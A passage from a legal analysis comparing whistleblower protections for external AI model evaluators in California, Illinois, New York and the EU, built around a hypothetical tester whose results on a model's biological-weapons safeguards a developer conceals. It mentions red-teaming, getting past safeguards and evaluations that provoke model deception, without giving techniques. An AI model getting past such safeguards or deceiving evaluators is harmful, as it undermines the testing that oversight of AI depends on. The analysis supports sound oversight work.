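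The ban on false statements matters most for concealed test results. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In the main version of the example, the developer had Ana's results when it announced that outside testing had found no serious risk. It might argue that it had repaired the safeguards by then. That could justify claiming that the released model was safe, but it would hardly justify a false account of what the testers found.

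A large developer can also break the law by leaving information out. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its safety framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If Ana's tests were among those assessments, a summary that omitted her result would probably break the law even if everything in it were true. The version of her case in which the danger is real but no law is broken therefore arises in California only if her tests fell outside the framework or if the developer is a smaller one, which has to publish only basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses.

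In the main version, section 1102.5 protects Ana against her own nonprofit if she works in California. It forbids an employer to punish an employee for reporting a breach of law, and its wording doesn't require that the employer committed the breach. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeals court held that the section covers reports of unlawful acts by third parties. The nonprofit therefore could not lawfully dismiss Ana for telling the Attorney General about the developer's false statement, or enforce an internal policy against such reports.

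However, the section doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee who has broken the confidentiality of trade-secret information. If Ana sent only her scores and a few transcripts, her nonprofit would struggle to use this exception, because a failed safeguard has little value to competitors. The nonprofit would have a better case if she had included details of how the developer trained the model. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 contain no such exception, which gives covered employees an advantage.

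None of this restrains the developer, because it doesn't employ Ana and her nonprofit is an organisation rather than an employee. If the developer responds to her report by refusing the nonprofit access to its next model, neither Ana nor the nonprofit has a claim under section 1102.5. The nonprofit must still keep Ana on its staff, even if the developer has made clear that it would restore access if she left.

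The Institute for Law & AI concludes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, either for making reports or for taking part in government investigations. That describes their position towards developers well, but Ana still has the same protection against retaliation by her own employer as other employees in California. She loses that too in the version of her case where the danger is lawful, because section 1102.5 requires a breach of law. An evaluator in another country would usually have neither kind of protection, because the institute reads the Labor Code as governing only employment contracts under California law.

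### How outside testers dropped out of the bill

California has twice come close to protecting evaluators. The whistleblower provisions in SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's earlier AI safety bill, would have covered contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He did not criticise the whistleblower provisions.

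In July 2025, Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, contained a clause specifically for evaluation organisations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 16 July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the clause covered any organisation that provided a large developer with goods or services for assessing or managing catastrophic risk, as well as that organisation's employees. It would have barred developers from using contracts to stop them from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. OpenAI's published testing terms, which require its approval for any "publication or disclosure", could not have blocked such a report.

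This clause would have prohibited contracts that prevented reports, but unlike the clause for a developer's own employees, it would not have prohibited retaliation. Ana's nonprofit could have reported without breaching its agreement, but the developer could still have ended its access in response. The July bill would also have required developers to disclose any limits on what outside testers could tell the public or government officials. The final law requires only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

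On 2 September the bill still protected "employees and contractors", according to a summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate. Three days later an amendment removed the contractors. The Assembly committee's September analysis of SB 53 states that, as a result, "third parties, such as red-teamers or auditors, are not protected" (red-teamers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses). The July clause had used the phrase "assessment, management, or addressing of catastrophic risk" to describe outside organisations that should have a right to report. The final act uses almost the same words to limit which employees are covered.

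The committee's analysis described the removal only as one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the San Francisco Public Press more detail, saying that AI companies had warned of bad publicity and leaks of proprietary information, and that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly. Wiener told the newspaper he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who had been involved.

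Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had objected to the whistleblower provisions in general. They argued that California already protected people who report illegal acts, and that illegality was a clearer standard than a "specific and substantial danger", especially in research, where experts may disagree about what counts as a risk. This is a fair objection to protecting reports of dangers that break no law, but it doesn't justify giving an outside tester who reports a violation of the law less protection than an employee who reports the same violation.

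The worry about leaks isn't a strong reason to exclude evaluators either. The July clause allowed reports only to officials and the developer. The final act exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and directs officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. Legislators could have applied the same safeguards to evaluators' reports. Federal laws on aviation, vehicles and railways already protect contractors who report hazards, according to the Public Press.

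### Could an outside tester count as an employee?

SB 53 does not define "employee". Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this omission. However, the omission could help some testers, who may be able to argue that they are employees whatever their contracts call them.

Ana could base one such argument on the act's wording. A covered employee is "an employee" responsible for assessing certain risks, and the definition doesn't specify the employer. Ana's nonprofit employs her to assess those risks. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to enter into a contract that prevents "a covered employee" from reporting, and the developer's agreement with her nonprofit could be such a contract. The act also requires courts to interpret it liberally.

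But the argument will probably fail. Other parts of the act imply that covered employees work for the developer, which must post notices for them in its workplaces and can still discipline or dismiss them for unrelated conduct. The July bill had a separate clause for the staff of outside organisations, which suggests that the word "employee" did not already include them. A judge might also consult the September analysis, which states explicitly that red-teamers and auditors have no protection.

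A self-employed tester whom the developer pays has a better argument. Since 2020 California has used the "ABC test", now in section 2775 of the Labor Code, to decide who is an employee for most purposes of that code. The test presumes that anyone who provides labour or services for pay is an employee. To rebut this, the company that hired the person must prove all three of the following:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control in doing the work, both on paper and in practice.
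- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent business or trade of the same kind.

Suppose the developer hires Ana directly for two weeks of biological testing. She may choose her own questions and methods, which helps the developer meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because the developer builds and sells AI models, has employees who test them for the same dangers, and must describe in its safety framework how it assesses catastrophic risks. A court could easily decide that such testing is part of the developer's usual business. If Ana normally works at a university and has never sold testing services before, the developer will also struggle to meet the third condition.

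If the developer fails to meet any one of the conditions, Ana is an employee. She would then almost certainly be a covered employee, because the developer hired her to assess the risk of a catastrophe. She could report a danger even if it broke no law, and the developer could not enforce her confidentiality agreement to stop her. If she did the same testing through a nonprofit, she would have no protection against the developer.

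An external tester could fail to qualify as an employee for several reasons. California exempts genuine contracts between businesses from the ABC test if they meet a long list of conditions, including that the contractor can work for other clients and negotiate its own rates. A professional tester with a company and several customers might qualify for that exemption. Courts would then apply an older test from *S. G. Borello & Sons v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1989), which depends mainly on whether the hiring company has the right to control how the person does the work. Testers who design their own evaluations would often not count as employees under that test. A volunteer would also have trouble relying on the ABC test, because its presumption of employment applies only to paid work.

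The developer would also argue that legislators deliberately excluded contractors from SB 53. The evaluator could reply that they excluded only real contractors, and that the ABC test identifies people whom a company has wrongly labelled as contractors. The Institute for Law & AI thinks contractors who work full-time for one developer under long contracts could plausibly argue they are employees. A specialist who spends a few days on an expert panel would find it harder to persuade a judge, even though the ABC test sets no minimum length of service. Developers would have good reason to fight such a claim, because losing could expose them to demands for wages and benefits from many other contractors.

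Another possibility is joint employment, in which two organisations employ the same person. In *Martinez v. Combs* (2010), a farmer failed to pay his strawberry pickers, and they sued the merchants who bought his fruit. The California Supreme Court recognised three ways to employ someone under the state's wage rules: controlling their wages, hours or working conditions; allowing them to work when one could prevent it; or hiring them in the ordinary sense. Although the farmer depended on the merchants' business, the court held that the merchants did not employ the pickers because they had no power over whether the pickers worked for him or what he paid them.

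Most developers have a similar relationship with the staff of evaluation organisations. A developer can end a test, but it doesn't set Ana's salary and can't dismiss her from the nonprofit. Embedded evaluators have a slightly stronger case. The six METR employees at Anthropic use the company's equipment and sit in its offices, so Anthropic probably controls some of their working conditions. But METR hires them, pays them and decides what they conclude. Because *Martinez* concerned unpaid wages, a court might also use a stricter definition in a whistleblower case.

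Joint employment is therefore an awkward argument for evaluators, because to win they would have to show that the developer controlled their work, when the value of their findings depends on showing that they worked independently.

### Reporting without protection

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. The report covers the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Ana, her nonprofit and a self-employed tester can all use this channel. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. The act exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it does not protect members of the public who submit them from retaliation or lawsuits.

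The channel is also poorly suited to evaluators' findings. Ana has found a dangerous ability, but nobody has used it to hurt anyone, so there hasn't been an incident. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, but it doesn't count during an evaluation designed to provoke it, which is where evaluators usually see it. The internal incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI disclosed to METR could come closer to qualifying, but they would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

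The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline is a better channel for concealed results. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the hotline takes calls from "persons" with information about possible violations of state or federal law, so callers need not be employees. The Attorney General must refer the calls to the appropriate authority and keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review, but the developer may well guess who called once an investigation begins.

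It's uncertain what either office would do about a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act without a breach of law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. If a large developer makes a false statement, however, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the act sets no such penalty for them.

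### Penalties and the position in 2026

The penalty for retaliation is much smaller. Under section 1102.5, an employer can be fined up to $10,000 per violation, and SB 53 did not raise that limit. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.002 percent of revenue. If Ana's nonprofit dismissed her under pressure from the developer, the nonprofit, not the developer, would be liable for the fine.

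A lawsuit by the whistleblower could cost an employer more. The institute expects successful claimants to recover damages, while Tech Policy Press criticizes SB 53 for leaving remedies unclear and lacking compensatory and punitive damages. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 mention court orders and lawyers' fees but not damages, although they preserve remedies under other state laws. Covered employees who report a breach of law can also sue under section 1102.5, so the uncertainty matters most to those who report a danger that breaks no law.

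Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53. In June 2026, the copy of the main section in the legal database Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1* (2025), still listed only the original act as its source. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised annual reports on the disclosures it has reviewed, which should provide the first official information about how people use the law. The Attorney General does not have to include disclosures by anyone other than covered employees, so the reports may omit warnings from outside evaluators.

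## Illinois and New York: required audits, unprotected auditors

Illinois and New York have followed California in regulating frontier AI. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither helps an evaluator who reports before then. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, and says it goes further than the other two because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Act's whistleblower clause does not cover these auditors, but an amendment at the end of the Act gives their staff some protection. New York's law requires no audits and has no whistleblower clause, so evaluators there depend on an older labour statute.

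### The auditor's job

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Audits of compliance with these requirements become mandatory on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The audit report does not have to cover whether a model is dangerous, but the question will often come up, because releasing a dangerous model may violate the developer's own framework.

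The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An evaluation organisation could qualify, or an accounting firm that brought in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest". The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer also picks the auditor, and the Act doesn't prevent it from picking a more accommodating one the following year.

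Auditors get far better access than most evaluators. The developer must show them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of documents it has published under the Act. But it may require them to read the material on its premises, restrict their notes and copies, and impose "confidentiality requirements".

The audit report describes whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. It also lists the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it to certify the results. The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

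### When the developer redacts the finding

Suppose that in 2028 an auditor finds Ana's test results in the developer's files. The auditor compares them with the developer's public statement that outside testing found no serious risk, and reports that the statement was false. The developer redacts the passage, citing public safety, and mentions only some gaps in record-keeping in its summary.

The Act forbids most of this. A redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. That might justify hiding how Ana reworded her requests, but it would hardly justify hiding that the developer misreported her results. The developer must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. A misleading summary could violate the ban on false statements. A large developer faces a civil penalty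 of up to $1 million for a first violation of that ban and up to $3 million for a later one.

But only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, and receives the redacted report. Officials may ask the developer for access to the report, but the Act again provides it only "with redactions". Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain the full version sometimes, because they exempted unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests once the state holds them, but they didn't set out any way for the state to get them. The Attorney General could demand the documents in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect the developer.

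The auditor could supply that reason but has no direct way to report it to the state. Some countries require financial auditors to report certain findings to an authority, but the Illinois Act neither requires nor expressly allows AI auditors to do so. As in California, the Act's one public reporting channel is for critical safety incidents, which do not include concealed test results.

A careful auditor can still make concealment harder. The auditor can put hazardous details in an appendix, so that the developer has no excuse for redacting the conclusion. If the auditor finds a critical safety incident that the developer overlooked, telling the developer starts a 72-hour deadline for notifying the state. Because section 10 also governs the publication of audit reports, next year's auditor can compare the redacted copy with the original and record any improper redaction. But the developer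 would receive that report first too, and by then the public would have used the model for another year.

An auditor who went directly to the Attorney General would risk a lawsuit for breach of confidence. The auditor could reply that the Act allows confidentiality requirements only for certain purposes, such as protecting trade secrets and security, and that hiding a false statement from the Attorney General serves none of them. This argument is good and fits the older cases in which courts refused to enforce agreements that hid wrongdoing. But the developer would point out that legislators expressly permitted confidentiality requirements for auditors and made no exception for reports to the state.

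Auditors would do better to negotiate a reporting exception before they sign. The Act doesn't prevent them from insisting on one, and they have more bargaining power than ordinary evaluators because the developer needs an audit to comply with the law. They would have less if a rival firm were willing to work without the exception.

### Whom Illinois protects

Like California's, the Act's whistleblower clause protects covered employees, roughly those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General, the emergency management agency or a federal authority. To be protected, an outside auditor or tester would have to argue that "employee" includes people who work for someone else, an argument as unlikely to succeed as it is in California.

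Even covered employees get less protection than they would in California. The Act creates no private right to sue and lists no penalty for retaliation. A dismissed employee would have to bring a claim under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act.

Section 15 of that statute covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer" that the employee believes in good faith is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Unlike California's general statute, it therefore protects reports of dangers that break no law. But the danger must come from the employer's own conduct, and Ana works for the nonprofit, not for the developer whose model is dangerous.

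A new subsection, which also takes effect in January 2027, fills part of this gap. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing in good faith "any violation" of the AI Act. The subsection omits the words "of the employer" and does not limit who may receive the disclosure. If Ana works in Chicago and the developer makes its false statement in 2027, her nonprofit may not dismiss her for telling the Attorney General about it. An audit firm's employee who reports an unlawful redaction has the same protection.

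The subsection doesn't protect Ana in the version where the danger is lawful, because she has no violation to disclose. It might also not protect her if she is mistaken about a violation, because it refers to disclosing a violation in good faith, while the older subsections require only a good-faith belief in one. A lead auditor who is a partner in the firm may not count as an employee. The firm itself isn't covered, because the statute protects only individuals.

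The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, which strengthened the Whistleblower Act from January 2025, lets a court order reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs and up to $10,000 in additional damages for an employee who wins, and requires it to award the employee a further $10,000 penalty. The Attorney General can also investigate and sue. These remedies would give Ana's nonprofit good reason to resist a developer that wanted her removed.

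A developer that pressed an evaluation organisation to dismiss someone would probably face no claim for doing so. A 2025 bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2925*, proposed to prohibit retaliation "by an employer or third party", which could have covered such a developer. Section 15, as legislators restated it in July 2026, does not contain those words.

A self-employed tester might have a claim against the developer, because Illinois's 2025 changes brought in a version of the ABC test that California uses. The Illinois version is easier for a developer to satisfy, because the developer can meet the second condition by showing either that the work is outside its usual business or that the tester does it away from all of the developer's premises.

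*Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, says the amended Act excludes independent contractors. As in California, though, the label in Ana's contract alone wouldn't determine whether she is one.

If Ana tests the model from home, it doesn't matter whether testing is part of the developer's usual business. She would probably have to rely on the third condition, an independently established trade, profession or business, and argue that a university biologist hired for two weeks has no independent testing business. The developer would answer that biology is her established profession. If she won, she could report the model's danger even if no law was broken. The definition doesn't mention wages, so turning down the developer's money would not automatically exclude her.

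Evaluators who work in a developer's offices could argue that they are its employees. A literal reading of the test could support them, because they work on the developer's premises and their testing may well be part of its usual business. The statute also requires the developer to have at least one employee in Illinois. A court might still be reluctant to treat people as the developer's employees when another organisation hires and pays them.

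### New York's law without a whistleblower clause

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Earlier drafts had required independent audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final version does neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

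New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still matters to an evaluator because it bans the same false statements as the California and Illinois laws. In the main version of Ana's case, the developer's claim about outside testing would violate the act and carry the same maximum penalties as in Illinois. The act also preserves rights and remedies under existing statutes, including New York's general whistleblower law.

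Ana would have a specialised office to write to. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit on 17 November to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit was still hiring. A separate office in the Department of Financial Services will handle incident reports, including reports from the public, though it need not review those.

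The financial services office may also consider new reporting and publication requirements. For example, it could ask developers to publish the conditions under which outsiders tested a model. That would make concealment harder, but it wouldn't protect Ana's job.

### Who counts as an employee under section 740

New York's general whistleblower law is section 740 of the Labor Law. Until late January 2022, its definition of an employee covered only people who worked for pay under an employer's control and direction, as printed in Thomson Reuters' *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021). The current definition, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), also includes "natural persons employed as independent contractors" who carry out work "in furtherance of an employer's business enterprise" and "who are not themselves employers".

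A self-employed Ana fits this wording well. She is an individual, the developer hired her, and testing a model before its release helps the developer's business. Unlike in California or Illinois, she doesn't have to show that her contract mislabelled her. But she could lose the protection if she hired even one assistant, because she would then be an employer herself. She could also lose it if she contracted through her own company, because the developer could argue that it had hired the company and not a natural person.

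The law protects reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer" that the employee reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A self-employed tester's employer is the developer, so she would be protected if she reported either the false statement or the dangerous model, even if the danger broke no law. The protection covers reports to a federal, state or local agency, the police, a court, Congress or a state legislature, but not to a newspaper.

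Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to alert a supervisor at the developer and give the developer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that a warning would lead to concealment or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The developer already had her results when it published its false account of them, so she could probably rely on one of these exceptions. She would be prudent to keep proof that someone with authority had read the results.

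If the developer cancelled her contract in response, she would have two years to sue. A court could order the developer to reinstate her, pay her lost fees and legal costs, and pay a penalty of up to $10,000, with punitive damages if it acted wilfully or maliciously. But section 740 doesn't invalidate confidentiality agreements or grant immunity from suit. If the developer sued her for breach of contract, she could argue that the lawsuit was itself a penalty for her report, since the law forbids an employer to "penalize" an employee for reporting. A court might instead treat the suit as ordinary contract enforcement.

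Ana would be worse off in New York as an employee of the nonprofit. The developer has not hired her, so she is not its independent contractor. The nonprofit can't claim the protection on her behalf, because it is an employer and not a natural person. As the nonprofit's employee, she is protected under section 740 only for reports about the nonprofit's own activities, but the developer released the model and misdescribed her tests. New York has no equivalent of the new Illinois subsection on violations of the AI Act. The nonprofit could therefore dismiss her for the report without breaking section 740, even if the developer had broken the RAISE Act.

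The nonprofit knows that the developer has misled the public, and it expects its staff to keep quiet. Ana could try to bring her report within the law by arguing that this silence is a practice "of the employer" that endangers public safety. The same argument could help her in Illinois in the lawful-danger version. Its obvious weakness is that the danger comes from a model the nonprofit neither built nor released, and keeping a developer's secrets is usually lawful. Her case would be much stronger if the nonprofit had taken part in the deception, for example by approving the developer's false description of her tests before publication.

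## The European Union: the whistleblower directive and breaches of the AI Act

In New York, Ana's nonprofit could dismiss her for reporting the developer, because the breach was not her own employer's. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), by contrast, protects people who learn through their work of a breach of EU law, either at their own organisation or at another one they deal with. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. As written, it gives external evaluators much more protection than the American state laws do. But it doesn't protect warnings about a danger that breaks no EU rule, and it depends on national laws that differ between member states.

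Suppose that Ana and her nonprofit are in Berlin and that the developer sells its model throughout the EU.

### How Article 87 connects the two laws

The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly in every member state, while the whistleblower directive requires each state to pass its own laws. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them.

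The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, said in November 2025 that this protection would start on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that some protection already existed, because the AI Act is a product safety law and the directive already covered product safety. An evaluator who reported in the spring of 2026 would have to rely on that argument.

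EU legislators usually extend the directive by adding a law to its annex, which a 2019 note by the Council of the EU describes as an exhaustive list. They did this for their laws on digital markets and crypto-assets. The official consolidated text of December 2024, six months after they adopted the AI Act, contains no such addition for AI. Article 87 of the AI Act should have the same effect as an addition to the annex, but a national law that copied the annex in 2021 won't mention AI unless the state has updated it since.

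### Who can claim protection

Article 4 of the directive covers people in the private or public sector who learn of a breach "in a work-related context". They include employees, civil servants, the self-employed, volunteers, trainees, former workers, and anyone working under the supervision and direction of "contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". The list is a minimum, so people in other working relationships can qualify.

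Ana qualifies as an employee of the nonprofit, and the directive covers breaches at "another organisation with which the reporting person is or was in contact" through work. She therefore doesn't need to show that the nonprofit is a contractor or supplier. That point is open to dispute, because the nonprofit tests models for free and the directive defines neither word. The developer could argue that a supplier sells something, and Ana could reply that her nonprofit supplies a service under a written agreement, whether or not anyone pays for it.

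Ana therefore loses no protection by refusing the developer's money. A specialist who joins an expert panel without pay could qualify as a volunteer, and a paid specialist could qualify as self-employed. A self-employed tester who hires an assistant keeps the directive's protection, but might lose protection under New York's law.

Civil servants qualify as well, but the directive does not override national rules on classified information or member states' responsibility for national security. If Ana worked for a government institute and her superiors had classified the test results, the directive would not entitle her to disclose them.

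The nonprofit can't be a whistleblower itself, because the directive defines a reporting person as a "natural person" (a human being). However, Article 4(4) extends the protective measures to legal entities that the reporting person owns, works for or is connected with through work. The nonprofit's protection therefore depends on an individual making the report. A letter sent only in the organisation's name could leave everyone less protected than the same letter from Ana or the nonprofit's director. The measures also cover colleagues who could suffer retaliation for Ana's report and individuals who help her in confidence.

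### Does withdrawing access count as retaliation?

The directive defines retaliation as any "direct or indirect act or omission" in a work-related context that is prompted by a report and causes unjustified harm to the person who made it. The examples in Article 19 include dismissal, a bad reference, damage to someone's reputation, loss of business, early termination of a contract for goods or services, cancellation of a licence, and blacklisting under a formal or informal agreement within an industry. The article also bans threats of retaliation.

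Article 19 doesn't limit the ban on retaliation to employers. Suppose the developer tells the nonprofit that it will provide no more models while Ana works there, and the nonprofit dismisses her. In California, only the nonprofit would have broken the law. Under the directive, the dismissal is retaliation by the nonprofit and the threat is indirect retaliation by the developer.

The directive's examples of retaliation do not include withdrawing model access. Ending a test halfway is close to terminating a contract for services, and the nonprofit could also argue that it held a licence to use the model. A refusal to share the next model is a harder case because the nonprofit had no right to it. But the definition of retaliation includes omissions, and the examples are not exhaustive, so a refusal prompted by Ana's report should count.

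The developer could object that the nonprofit, not Ana, suffered the harm. Ana could reply that she can't do her job without models to test. The nonprofit could also bring its own claim, because Article 19 bans retaliation against everyone "referred to in Article 4", a group that includes connected organisations.

The rules on proof favour Ana more clearly than the nonprofit. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, a court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove that they acted on "duly justified grounds". A developer might meet that test by showing that it had stopped all outside testing to save money. But Article 21(5) refers only to harm "suffered by the reporting person", so a court could require the nonprofit to prove the developer's motive without the presumption.

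Blacklisting raises a similar problem. If several developers agreed to avoid Ana's nonprofit, their agreement would fit the example in Article 19. The example would not apply if each developer decided on its own that the nonprofit was too risky. Each refusal could still be retaliation under the general definition, but the nonprofit would have trouble showing that a company it had never worked with was reacting to the report.

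States must provide full compensation for retaliation, temporary court orders where appropriate, and penalties that deter it. A court could easily order the nonprofit to pay Ana's lost salary. It would probably be much more reluctant to order a developer to give an outsider access to an unreleased model. Damages wouldn't make up for losing that access either, because an organisation that tests for free loses little income when the testing stops.

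### Immunity from suit

Under Article 21, a person who reports in accordance with the directive "shall not incur liability of any kind" for the disclosure, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach. The immunity defeats claims for breach of contract, breach of secrecy, defamation and copyright infringement. Ana would only have to show that she met the directive's conditions, whereas the American public-policy defence depends on how a judge weighs competing interests.

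The directive also treats disclosing a trade secret in a qualifying report as lawful under EU trade-secret law. The authority that receives the secret may use it only as needed for proper follow-up. This largely answers developers' concern that a report to a regulator would leak valuable information to competitors.

The word "necessary" limits how much Ana can send. She would remain liable under ordinary law for disclosing anything that doesn't help reveal the breach, such as details of how the developer trained the model. She is immune from liability for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right, such as hacking. Ana got her results from tests the developer had agreed to, so that exception doesn't apply to her.

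The nonprofit signed the confidentiality agreement, so the developer might sue it rather than Ana. Article 21(7) gives immunity in legal proceedings to "persons referred to in Article 4", so it should cover the nonprofit as a connected organisation. But the protective measures apply to such organisations only "where relevant", and a developer would probably argue that they do not apply to an organisation that promised secrecy. Accepting that argument would defeat much of the purpose of protecting the whistleblower's employer.

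Someone who knowingly reports false information faces penalties and may have to pay compensation. A person who makes an honest mistake is still protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it.

### Going to the public

Article 15 of the directive also protects people who go to a newspaper or otherwise publish what they know, in certain cases. Ana can publish if she first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can publish immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach puts the public in "imminent or manifest danger", for instance because the damage could be irreversible. She can also publish without first reporting to the authority if doing so would put her at risk of retaliation, or if the authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively,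 for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

A model on public sale that helps people make biological weapons could well meet the test of imminent or manifest danger. Ana would still be safer reporting to an authority first, because a court might later disagree that the danger was imminent. She should also leave out the wording that got past the safeguards, since publishing it would not be "necessary" to reveal the breach.

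Article 15 doesn't affect national rules that protect direct disclosures to the press. Human rights law gives separate protection, which the European Court of Human Rights has applied to an audit firm's employee who leaked documents to a journalist.

### Contracts can't remove these rights

Article 24 requires states to ensure that no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" can waive or limit the directive's rights. OpenAI's published terms forbid any disclosure without its written approval. Neither a term like this nor an internal policy at Ana's nonprofit can stop her from making a protected report in Germany. The rule also covers agreements to settle future disputes by private arbitration.

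EU law therefore already provides most of what a negotiated reporting exception would, as long as the report concerns a breach. Someone in Ana's position can also report to an authority without going to the developer first, although the directive encourages internal reporting where it would work and carries no risk of retaliation. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel for their own staff, but opening it to outsiders is optional.

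### Which duties a concealed finding would breach

Ana is protected only if she reports a breach of EU law, so her protection depends on what the AI Act requires of developers, which it calls providers. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the main duties as they have stood since the July 2026 amendments. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, except for some open-source models. A provider whose model has "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

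A systemic risk is roughly one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely, with significant effects on matters such as public health or security, according to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has these abilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the European rules cover more models.

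| What the developer does | Relevant duty | Does it break the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model without repairing the safeguards that Ana got past | Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | Probably, unless other measures reduce the risk enough |
| Leaves her results out of its technical documentation | Record the testing process and evaluation results (Article 53) | Probably, if her tests were part of the model's evaluation |
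| Keeps no record of attempts to get past the safeguards | Conduct and document adversarial testing (Article 55) | Yes |
| Hides an attack in which someone used the model to kill people | Report serious incidents without undue delay (Article 55) | Yes, but Ana has found no such attack |
| Tells the public falsely that testers found no serious risk | None in these two articles | Not by itself |

In the main version of the example, the developer breaches Californian law by making a false public statement. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act contain no equivalent ban. But the directive also protects people who report information about "attempts to conceal" a breach, and the statement looks very much like an attempt to conceal the developer's failure to deal with a known risk. If the statement misled consumers who pay for the product, it could also breach EU consumer law, which the directive covers.

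Ana's report should therefore concentrate on the danger the developer hasn't fixed and the missing records, and use the public statement as evidence. She probably hasn't seen the technical documentation, which the developer gives to the authorities only on request, but she doesn't need to, because the directive covers "reasonable suspicions". A developer that omits her result in public may well have omitted it from the documentation too, and the Commission can request it and check.

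### Unreleased models

External evaluators do much of their work before release, and the AI Act largely excludes that period. Under Article 2(8), as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the provider places it on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, an exemption that would not cover a commercial model.

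The exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model, not on when Ana tested it. If she finds the danger in March and the developer releases the model in the EU in May, the duties apply from May. By then, the developer must have dealt with the risk she found. The directive covers information from past work, so she can use her March results in her report.

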